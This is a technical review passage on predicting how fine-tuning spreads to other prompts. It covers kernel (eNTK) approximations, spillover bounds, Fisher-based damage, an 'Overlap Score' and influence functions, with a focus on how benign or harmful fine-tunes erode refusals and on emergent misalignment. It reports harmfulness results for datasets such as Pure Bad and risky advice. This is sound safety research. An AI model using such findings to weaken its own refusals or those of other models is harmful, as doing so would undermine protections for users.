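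When Awasthi and colleagues added such a penalty to a small attention network, the parameters moved much less, but spillover was still large wherever overlap was large. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that parameter changes of similar size can have quite different effects on a model's broader abilities.

The bound weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction available and each new example adds directions. Adding the ordinary prompt B to the worked example makes the tangent space two-dimensional. One direction in that space leaves D's margin unchanged, so γ and the bound both fall to zero, even though D's margin still rises by 2.19. A low overlap therefore does not ensure low spillover. With 1,000 training examples, the bound may guarantee almost nothing even if the average direction strongly affects the lookalikes.

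### Conditions and experiments

In a non-linear model, the gradients change during training, and the parameters can leave the initial tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that movement outside this space is at most proportional to the square of the residual, while movement inside it is at least proportional to the residual. For a small enough edit, the movement inside dominates. The proof holds only in this case, which is called the kernel regime.

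The requirement that the edit be "small enough" may be severe for refusal data, because the permitted edit shrinks with the fourth power of the smallest singular value of the training gradients. That fourth power is 0.64 for A and B, which have a kernel value of 0.2, but 0.0001 for two near-duplicates with a kernel value of 0.99. A dataset with hundreds of similar harmful requests and almost identical apologies would probably not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes squared error instead of the usual log-probability loss, and the experiments did not include a language model.

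Awasthi and colleagues experimented with linear models, two-layer networks and a network with one attention layer. They trained each on a mixture of two input populations, then changed the labels on a few examples from one population and measured the spillover to the other. In one set-up, the inputs of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and they varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they were identical. In the attention network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493.

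They also tested input distance as a rival predictor. Here the two populations had the same mean, but the evaluation population was more spread out, so its inputs typically lay further from the training examples. Spillover increased with distance, the opposite of what one would expect from a nearest-neighbour rule.

This refutes Euclidean distance, but not similarity measures in general. In a linear model, the gradient on an input is the input itself, so inputs with larger norms respond more strongly to any weight change. A measure that compares only directions, such as cosine similarity, would not have produced this error, and in the subspace experiment, spillover was greater when inputs shared directions. The results don't show whether gradients predict spillover better than a good similarity measure on real prompts.

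### Damage that the first gradient does not show

The researchers who formulated the Alignment Instability Condition argue that an unrelated fine-tune does not stay harmless to refusals, even if refusals depend on only a few directions in parameter space. If its updates were random, it would rarely touch those directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random update would have about one part in 70 million of its squared length in any given set of 100 directions.

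The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities on a set of prompts are to changes in each parameter direction. After a small parameter change Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the output distribution has changed, is about ½ Δᵀ F Δ. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any reference prompts. Treating the divergence as damage also assumes that the starting model's answers to those prompts are already ideal.

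The condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few eigenvectors of F account for nearly all of the sensitivity.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient, g, is almost at right angles to those eigenvectors.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the parameters move along the gradient, the gradient itself turns towards the sensitive directions.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a short time t, the parameters change by

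−t g + ½ t² H g + an error of order t³

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning error. The first term is the straight path that the starting gradient predicts. The product H g describes how the path bends. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but H g has one of size κ, weighted by the sensitivity, then the drift into those directions is ½ κ t². Damage is half the square of the drift, or κ² t⁴ / 8.

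A model with two parameters shows how side effects can grow during fine-tuning. Suppose changing a is harmless, changing b causes damage of ½b², and both start at zero. If the fine-tuning error is −a − ab, the first gradient step changes only a. Once a is above zero, training also increases b. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the damage is about t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. A developer who checked only the first steps would see almost no damage.

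If the first gradient has a small sensitive component δ, measured with the same weighting, it causes a drift of δt. This drift exceeds the curvature term until t reaches 2δ/κ, and damage grows roughly with the square of time until then. The fourth-power law therefore holds only if training is long enough for the curvature term to exceed the drift from δ, but short enough for the expansion to hold.

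The published proof also has a gap, because its estimate of the damage includes an error of order t³, where t is time. This error is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the lower bound does not follow as stated. If the first gradient has exactly no effect on the output probabilities, the cubic term must vanish, because the divergence cannot be negative on either side of the starting point. Damage then grows as t⁴ or more slowly. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible, but this does not prove that damage is inevitable.

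### The Overlap Score experiment

To test the geometry, the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The three benign datasets were dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca instructions and 100 GSM8K maths problems. Three others, which looked less dangerous than they were, contained risky financial advice, bad medical advice and 100 Alpaca instructions that an earlier gradient method had identified as harmful to safety. The last, Pure Bad, contained harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

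| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
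| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The Overlap Score is ΔWᵀ F ΔW, where ΔW is the change in the weights and F is computed from 100 safe answers, both after a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the two bad-advice datasets and Pure Bad from the benign ones. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca instructions, although full fine-tuning on them raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. The researchers suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this. The Alpaca case is the most important because a developer could recognise bad medical advice by reading it, but might not recognise these instructions as harmful. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K left Llama's harmfulness rating almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the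 claim that damage is unavoidable.

The score is presented as a way to assess risk in advance, but it uses ΔW, the weight change after training, so it is not a forecast. Computing it does avoid the need to generate and judge answers. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so some of its success may reflect larger updates rather than more dangerous directions.

Jung and colleagues use a related calculation before training to select examples whose combined step improves a target task while keeping ½ Δᵀ F Δ within a budget. They take F and the gradients from the starting model. The guarantee is loose, because a divergence of 0.02 still allows the average probability of an undesirable answer to rise by ten percentage points. The method also models the fine-tune as one step with fixed gradients, so it would not account for drift caused by curvature.

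The Overlap Score experiment did not measure that drift either. The paper describes the necessary curvature calculation as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full Hessian, but the law needs only H g, which a developer can estimate by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again. Two gradients over the dataset would be enough for a rough estimate of κ before training.

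### How well the assumptions hold

Some direct evidence supports low-rank sensitivity. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated F separately for the modules of a model before safety training. On average, the leading direction in each module accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions.

But a small set of sensitive directions may also matter for things other than safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked at the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five models. When they kept only the part of a later update that lay in these directions, it preserved more of the update's effect than an equally large random part did. This held whether the update taught maths or harmful answers. They defined the directions by weight changes instead of by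 F, so the result does not refute the low-rank condition, but it suggests that useful fine-tunes may often move along the sensitive directions from the start.

Evidence on initial orthogonality is mixed too. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the first gradient step was already coupled to this behaviour. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 benign examples and tracked its movement towards weights produced by harmful training. The movement was fast at first and then slowed, whereas curvature coupling implies a slow start. But most of the drop in the safety score came later. The score fell from 5.0 to 4.0 during the fast movement and then to below 1.0. The experiment is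 also only an indirect test, because the directions it tracked differ from the eigenvectors of F.

Fine-tuning can change how sensitive refusals are to weight changes. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples increased the largest eigenvalue for refusals 11.2-fold in one module of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The starting F would understate how much later weight changes in that module affect refusals. Random subsets and subsets with high or low gradient conflict damaged refusals to a similar degree, which suggests that filtering data by its starting gradients may not help much.

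The assumption of an ideal starting model fits safety fine-tunes especially poorly. A developer runs one because the model's refusals are not yet ideal, so the first gradient step should improve them. The theory fits better if the protected skill is answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusal training could then leave those answers unchanged at first and cause over-refusal later.

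### Whether both results can hold

Both results can hold, but they cover largely different cases. If the overlap with a set of prompts is well above zero, every possible first gradient affects those prompts, so initial orthogonality fails. If the first gradient has no effect on them, the overlap is zero and the spillover bound gives no information. The same fine-tune could fall under the first case for paraphrases and the second for translations.

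The spillover bound supports forecasting with gradients from the start of fine-tuning when the edit is small and the overlap is large. However, it gives only a population average, without the direction of the change or a value for each prompt. The Alignment Instability Condition means that a gradient product of zero is weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

Kernel regression can predict some of the damage that the first gradient misses. Suppose an untrained prompt P has a kernel value of 0 with A and 0.4 with B. The first gradient has no effect on P, because B's residual starts at zero. But B's weight over the whole run is −1.04, so kernel regression predicts a change of 0.4 × −1.04 = −0.42 in P's margin. The training path bends here even though no prompt's gradient changes. A fixed kernel misses only the bending caused by changing gradients, which is feature learning.

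*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still behave differently after the same training step. This can happen because models with different parameters can compute the same function but have different gradients. Testing the starting model's answers therefore cannot guarantee how it will behave after fine-tuning, and cannot replace examining its gradients.

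## Tests of the kernel approximation on fine-tuned language models

A fixed kernel makes forecasting easy, but the theorems guarantee a fixed kernel only for small edits or very wide networks. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ordinary language model behaves as if its kernel were fixed, and later work on the question builds on it. The tests used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news stories by topic.

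### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five training sets with 16 examples per label and five with 64, so each set had between 32 and 384 examples. On each set, they fine-tuned the model and ran kernel regression with the eNTK of the starting model, then compared the accuracy of the two methods on test examples.

The gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning depended heavily on how the task was phrased. The standard method adds a new output layer to the model for each task. Malladi and colleagues instead used a prompt to turn each task into word prediction. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". On some tasks, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points with the standard method but by only 3 points with a prompt.

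The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the tasks, with prompts and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per label | Kernel, 16 per label | Fine-tuning, 64 per label | Kernel, 64 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
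| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 83.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Question type (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues consider a task solved if the kernel reaches at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. They count 12 of the 14 tasks as solved, or 10 if the kernel has to meet this threshold at both dataset sizes. More training data did not always narrow the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning. On SNLI, the gap grew from 8 to 12 points when the training set was four times as large.

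Malladi and colleagues attribute kernel behaviour to a good prompt, which makes the task resemble pretraining. The model can then almost do the task already, so the residuals start small and small parameter changes are enough. They prove that kernel behaviour follows if the starting residuals shrink to zero as the model gets wider. The kernel's failures partly fit this account. The TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon, which gives little indication of what to predict, and the MPQA prompt was meant to follow a sentence, although many of the examples are one or two words long. But the kernel also solved two tasks on which the starting model did little better than chance, and it did poorly on SNLI, where the starting model did much better than chance. Malladi and colleagues have no explanation for these exceptions.

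Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early steps of Adam, when its updates depend on the signs of the gradient. The kernel is the inner product of one prompt's gradient with the signs of the other's. It is asymmetric, which makes kernel regression awkward, so they also tested a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. The two versions did about equally well on most tasks. On TREC with 16 examples per label, however, the asymmetric kernel reached only 23% accuracy and the symmetric one 58%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning with Adam. Neither kernel covers the later stages of training, and they cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

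### What equal accuracy leaves open

To predict which prompts a fine-tune will reach, the kernel's predictions must match the fine-tuned model's on individual prompts, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this. On SST-2, fine-tuning misclassified 11.0% of the reviews and the kernel misclassified 11.7%. If none of these errors coincided, the two would disagree on 22.7% of the reviews.

Malladi and colleagues therefore made two further checks. In the first, they added the starting gradients multiplied by the actual weight change to the starting outputs, and compared the result with the fine-tuned model's outputs. In the second, they compared the kernel before and after training. Eight of the 14 tasks passed both checks and were solved by the kernel. The hand-picked thresholds were loose. A task passed the first check if this linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning,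 and the second if kernel entries changed by less than twice their starting size on average. With errors that large, a forecast of refusal margins would often be wrong about whether the model refuses a prompt.

The first check also uses the weight change from the finished run, so, like the Overlap Score, it is not a forecast.

These experiments did not cover text generation or refusals. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results do not show how the kernel performs on prompts that differ from the training set in language, style or intent. A refusal is a form of word prediction and needs no new output layer, which makes a safety fine-tune more like the prompted tasks. But the kernel approximation also requires the model to be close to the trained behaviour before fine-tuning, and on prompts that need safety training it often is not.

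### Keeping the model close to its starting weights

The mixed results led Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, to change the training instead of assuming that it stays linear. They add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and starting parameters. With squared error and gradient descent, they prove that after training time t

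distance moved ≤ 2 L ‖r‖ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the starting error on the training set, and L is the most the outputs can change when the parameters move a distance of 1. Without the penalty, the bound on the distance is 2L‖r‖t, which grows without limit as t increases, but with the penalty the distance never exceeds 2L‖r‖/λ.

Their second bound limits the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a linear model trained on the same data:

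gap ≤ 2 L² ‖r‖ (4 L′ ‖r‖ / λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ)

L′ measures how fast the gradients change as the parameters move, so it limits feature learning. As the penalty goes to zero, the bound becomes 4L²L′‖r‖²t², which grows with the square of training time. With a fixed penalty, the bound eventually grows only in proportion to time. The "+1" remains even if the network is exactly linear and L′ is zero. It seems to come from the penalty, which constrains the network's training but not the linear model's.

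The bound has limited use for forecasting reach because it covers only the outputs on the training inputs, and a developer already knows roughly what those will be. It also grows with training time, so it gives no fixed limit on the error of a long run.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, AdamW and the usual log-probability loss. The CoLA task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

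| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: gap to linear model | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap to linear model | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

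Strong penalties brought the model closer to its linear approximation, and a penalty of λ = 10 barely reduced accuracy. Weak penalties had the opposite effect on SST-2. With λ = 1, the parameters moved only a fifth as far as without a penalty, but the gap between the model and its linear approximation was 15% larger. Small parameter movement is therefore poor evidence that a linear forecast will work.

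They also asked whether the starting kernel predicts how well fine-tuning will go. They used the kernel's condition number, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, with a small constant added to both. In theory, the eigenvalues limit the final training error. In one set-up, tasks with lower condition numbers had higher accuracy: 89.5% on IMDb film reviews (condition number 9.6), 88.2% on Yelp reviews (39), 83.6% on SST-2 (451) and 73.3% on CoLA (2,320). With four tasks, accuracy would follow this order by chance one time in 24.

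The condition number did not help choose between ways of training on the same task. On IMDb, different choices of layers and weight matrices gave condition numbers from 9.6 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The condition number may therefore mostly reflect how hard a task is for the model. It is quick to compute. On Yelp, computing the kernel with 32 examples took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

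Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, found a similar pattern in the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. Tasks whose kernel eigenvalues decayed faster needed fewer training examples. This held within a group of three regression tasks and within a group of three classification tasks, though some of the decay rates were too close to separate reliably. Both results concern average performance on a task, and neither identifies which untrained prompts will change.

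### Direct measurements of kernel change

Three papers from 2026 measured more directly whether larger models stay near their starting kernels. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the model's answers, for example by comparing a maths answer with the correct one. For each of six published models, they built a linear approximation from the starting model and the actual weight change, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the published model and its approximation.

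The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, and it was 12.7 and 17.9 for the two trained with SFT. The fairest comparison is between two models that started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The one trained with reinforcement learning on maths had a divergence of 0.04, and the one trained with SFT on maths and code had a divergence of 17.9. The number of changed parameters does not explain the difference, since that SFT run left 69.5% of the parameters unchanged, a larger share than in two of the reinforcement learning runs.

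Even where the divergence is as low as 0.05, the two models' probabilities of a refusal at that point in the text can differ by up to 16 percentage points, which is enough to matter. The SFT models had also learned to write out long chains of reasoning, which probably changed them much more than training on a few thousand refusals would.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared the eNTK before and after training on 256 examples, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the gradients of its feed-forward layers. The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning but were spread widely after SFT. They do not describe the SFT run, so the difference could come from the data or the learning rate instead of the training method.

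These results favour a linear forecast for safety fine-tunes that use reinforcement learning, but the updates still depend on answers the model has not yet sampled.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) found much less change in the kernel under supervised training. Its method saves memory by sending gradients through only some of the token positions in a text. Kowsher and Chen trained Llama 3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using the last 100 positions. They compared the kernels before and after training with cosine similarity, which treats each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and equals 1 if the two lists are proportional. All the values were above 0.95, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they were between 0.92 and 0.97.

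The kernel in this test probably consists of inner products of activations at a given layer, as elsewhere in the paper, not gradients. If so, the result shows that the model's internal representations kept most of their arrangement, but it gives little information about how gradients in the earlier layers changed.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients and found even higher values. The researchers wanted to pick general training data that would help a model with medical, financial, legal or psychological tasks, and needed to know whether a kernel computed once would remain valid. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity to the starting kernel was mostly above 0.99 and never below 0.96, although the kernel's overall size changed.

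Scaling every kernel value by the same factor does limited harm to the forecast. If every value doubles, training follows the same path at twice the speed. The forecast for a completed run stays the same, because kernel regression multiplies one kernel matrix by the inverse of another and the factor cancels. A forecast for a run that stops early would get the size of the changes wrong but still rank the prompts correctly.

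### Whether the measurements conflict

Nguyen and colleagues seem to have found large kernel changes under SFT, and the other two groups small ones. The table shows how much the measurements differ.

| Work | Training | Kernel | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, short classification tasks | Gradients | Average relative change per entry | Below 2 on tasks the kernel solved |
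| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning and SFT | Gradients in feed-forward layers | Relative change of each entry | Near 0 for reinforcement learning, widely spread for SFT |
| Kowsher and Chen | Llama 3 8B, question answering | Probably activations | Cosine similarity | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models, specialist tasks | Gradients of summed outputs | Cosine similarity | Mostly above 0.99 |

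Much of the disagreement could come from the difference between relative change and cosine similarity as measures. If every entry doubles, the relative change is 100% but the cosine similarity is 1. Relative change also gives great weight to tiny entries. An entry that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has changed by 200%, though it hardly affects a forecast. Large entries dominate cosine similarity.

The choice of outputs also matters. Wang and colleagues take the gradient of the sum of all the model's outputs, which avoids computing a separate gradient for each output. If the outputs are logits, this sum is proportional to the average logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. They report that their shortcut ranks pairs of examples in nearly the same order as the standard kernel, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.95. But the standard kernel also adds up the couplings of every output,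 and Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The couplings of the few tokens that begin a refusal could change a great deal without visibly affecting the total.

So the results are compatible, but none of them shows what happens to the kernel of the refusal margin. A typical refusal fine-tune uses short answers and a few thousand examples, which makes it more like the training Wang and colleagues studied than like teaching a model long reasoning. This gives some reason for optimism about the kernel approximation, but it still has to be tested on the refusal margin directly.

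### How feature learning changes a kernel

A model with three parameters can show how the kernel changes. Each prompt has two numbers, one for dangerous-sounding words and one for harmful intent. A harmful request is (1, 1) and a harmless lookalike is (1, 0). The model computes one activation, h = b₁ × wording + b₂ × intent, and its refusal score is a × h. At the start, a = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so the model reacts only to the wording and both prompts score 1.

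The gradient with respect to a is the activation h, and the gradient with respect to the two b parameters is a times the prompt's two numbers. The kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = h(x) h(x′) + a² (x · x′)

At the start of training, the harmful request has a kernel value of 3 with itself and 2 with the lookalike. Training on the harmful request alone would therefore at first raise the lookalike's score two-thirds as much as the harmful request's.

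Now suppose that training raises the score of the harmful request and lowers that of the lookalike, with residuals of equal size. Take one step with a learning rate and residuals of 1:

- The two prompts push a in opposite directions by the same amount, so a stays at 1.
- Their pushes on b₁ also cancel, because both prompts contain the dangerous wording.
- Only the harmful request pushes on b₂, which rises from 0 to 1.

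The activation for the harmful request is now 2, and the lookalike's is still 1. The model has learned a feature, harmful intent, that it previously did not use. The harmful request's kernel value is now 6 with itself and 3 with the lookalike, so further training on it would raise the lookalike's score half as much as the harmful request's score. A forecast with the starting kernel would still use a ratio of two-thirds and predict too much over-refusal. Curvature coupling also comes from gradients that change during training, but in that case the change is harmful.

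With a learning rate of 0.1, one step would reduce the fraction only from 0.67 to 0.65. Ten such steps with the same residuals would reduce it to 0.49. Many small steps can therefore add up to as much feature learning as one large step.

The fraction also depends on the training data. When the harmful request is the only training example, a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the fraction to 0.59 instead of 0.5. Adding lookalikes to a refusal dataset trains the model more strongly to distinguish them from harmful requests, which is good for users but makes the starting kernel less reliable.

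### What pushes a fine-tune towards feature learning

The best-supported factor in the kernel's accuracy is how far the trained behaviour is from what the model already does. In the bound by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, the term for changing gradients grows with the square of the starting error. Malladi and colleagues found the kernel worked better with prompts that made a task resemble pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues varied this distance in a small experiment. They pretrained a network on handwritten digits, some of which were rare, then used reinforcement learning to teach it the rare ones. The rarer those digits had been, the less the starting kernel matched the correct labels and the more training steps the network needed. The effects of adding refusals to a chat model that already declines most harmful requests should therefore be easier to forecast than those of a base model's first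 safety training. They should also be easier to forecast when the refusals are in the model's own words than when someone else wrote them.

Evidence is mixed on whether the approximation gets worse with longer training. Nguyen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on hard maths problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, and the linear approximation began to fail. Kowsher and Chen saw nearly all the change in the first epoch (one pass through the data) and almost none in the next three. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the similarity was still 0.999 after 50 epochs, but on medical questions it fell from 0.999 to 0.994 over ten epochs. The difficulty of the data may explain the difference. Once a model fits a small dataset, the residuals vanish and it stops changing, whereas harder data keeps the residuals large, so training continues to change the features. If so, the number of epochs alone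 would be a poor guide to whether the approximation holds.

A higher learning rate should also encourage feature learning, since each step changes the weights more before the next gradient computation. Malladi and colleagues suspect this happened on AG News. The kernel solved the task, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy with Adam was too high for kernel behaviour. Wang and colleagues found no such effect when they raised the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.002, and the similarity stayed above 0.998. At 0.02, training failed. Their measure may be too coarse to detect the change that Malladi and colleagues suspect.

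There is less evidence on which layers to train. Training only the last layer keeps the kernel fixed by construction, but few fine-tunes are that limited. Wang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with IA3, a method that trains only a small set of scaling factors. After ten epochs, full fine-tuning had changed the kernel's direction most in all four models, although the differences were small. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity to the original kernel was 0.985 with full fine-tuning, 0.998 with LoRA and 1.000 with IA3. These results don't isolate the effect of training early or late layers, and they leave open how layer depth affects the spread of a trained behaviour.

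In theory, the width of the model should also matter. Sun and Raskutti prove that, for networks with attention layers, the kernel changes during fine-tuning by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the width. Unlike the proof by Malladi and colleagues, theirs does not need the starting residuals to vanish, but it does require pretraining to have left the weights close to their random starting values. This is hard to believe of a language model that learned most of its abilities in pretraining. Wang and colleagues also found the 1.5-billion-parameter model no less stable than the larger ones.

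### Why high average similarity can hide large errors

In the three-parameter example, the fraction of the push that reached the lookalike fell from two-thirds to one-half, even though the cosine similarity between the two kernels was still 0.97. With larger kernels, cosine similarity can stay high despite bigger changes, because each prompt accounts for a smaller part of the total.

In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other prompt. Half are harmful training prompts whose refusal margins must rise by 5. Another is a harmless lookalike with a starting margin of −3. Kernel regression forecasts that the lookalike's margin will rise by 4.9, which would raise its chance of refusal from 5% to 87%. If the model learns to separate this lookalike from all the other prompts, so that its kernel values with them fall to zero, the new kernel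 gives a forecast change of zero. The cosine similarity between the two kernels is still 0.990. At a similarity of 0.95, five of the 100 prompts could have separated completely.

The true result would lie between the two forecasts, depending on how early in training the separation happened. If the separation came late, the model would already have learned to refuse the lookalike, and only the training on ordinary prompts could reverse that.

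Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for errors of this kind. In it, training follows the starting kernel plus an error term, which can be as large as 14% of the kernel's overall size at a similarity of 0.99. The error need not be spread evenly, so all of it could fall on a few prompts.

Real kernels may be especially prone to this problem. Kowsher and Chen measured the effective rank of their kernels, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and found values between 1.5 and 5.2. At 1.5, a single direction accounts for at least 80% of the squared size that enters the cosine similarity. That direction probably reflects features all the prompts share, such as their format. The differences between a harmful request and its lookalike lie in the small remainder, where even a large change would barely lower the cosine similarity.

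A better test would compare the kernel before and after a short trial run, one prompt at a time. A developer could recompute each untrained prompt's couplings with the training prompts and see which had changed most. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests are the obvious ones to check first, since a good refusal dataset should teach the model to tell the two apart.

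## Tests of influence functions by retraining

Measuring the kernel before and after training tests an assumption behind the forecast, while a retraining test checks the forecast itself. Researchers change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the measured change in its outputs with the predicted one. They have mostly tested influence functions this way, usually by removing training data. A safety forecast has to predict the effect of adding data, which is harder.

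### Removing data and adding it

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The model's output on a prompt, such as its refusal margin, is then a function f(w) of all the weights. The influence of example i is the slope sᵢ of this function as that example's weight changes, measured with every weight at 1. The forecast for any other set of weights is a straight-line extrapolation:

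f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + the sum over i of sᵢ (wᵢ − 1)

Removing one example takes one weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is −sᵢ. For a group, the method adds up the slopes. A safety fine-tune takes every weight from 0 to 1, and the slopes at 0 are different numbers. With plain gradient descent, each one is the gradient product from the starting model, multiplied by the learning rate and the number of times training visits the example. (With Adam, the slopes at 0 are of little use, because even tiny weights on the examples produce nearly full-sized updates.)

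An invented example shows how much the choice of starting point matters. Suppose that n similar refusal examples raise a prompt's refusal margin by 5n / (n + 20), so that 100 examples raise it by 4.17. In the finished model, each example has a slope of 0.0069, which correctly predicts that removing one example lowers the margin by 0.007. But the slopes of all 100 examples add up to a predicted drop of 0.69, a sixth of the true change. In the starting model, the slope is 0.25 per example, which predicts a rise of 25, six times the true change. Both estimates would still rank prompts correctly if every prompt followed the same curve, but the ranking can be wrong too if some prompts saturate sooner than others. Kernel regression allows for some of this saturation.

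Matelsky and colleagues measured the effect of adding data by fine-tuning Phi-3 on single examples, which were sentences about invented things. Shared words strongly affected the probabilities of the other sentences, while shared meaning affected them weakly. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was no more likely to conclude that A is bigger than C than that C is bigger than A.

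### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of success in removal tests is the linear datamodeling score. For one test prompt, researchers compute it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each leaving out the same fraction of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the test prompt, usually the loss on a given text.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the influence scores of the missing examples.
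4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured outputs across the subsets.

The reported score is the average over test prompts, and its meaning depends on how much training data is left out. Ilyas and Engstrom leave out between 1% and 20%, while *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets that each leave out half of the training text.

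The score is of limited use for safety fine-tunes because it measures how well a method ranks datasets for a fixed prompt, whereas a developer forecasting reach wants to compare prompts for a fixed dataset. Suppose that two training examples have true influences of 2 and 1 on prompt P, and of 0.5 and 0.25 on prompt Q. A method that estimates 0.2 and 0.1 for P and 5 and 2.5 for Q gets a perfect score on both prompts, because it orders the datasets correctly each time. But it predicts that the two examples together will affect Q far more than P, when they actually affect P four times as much as Q.

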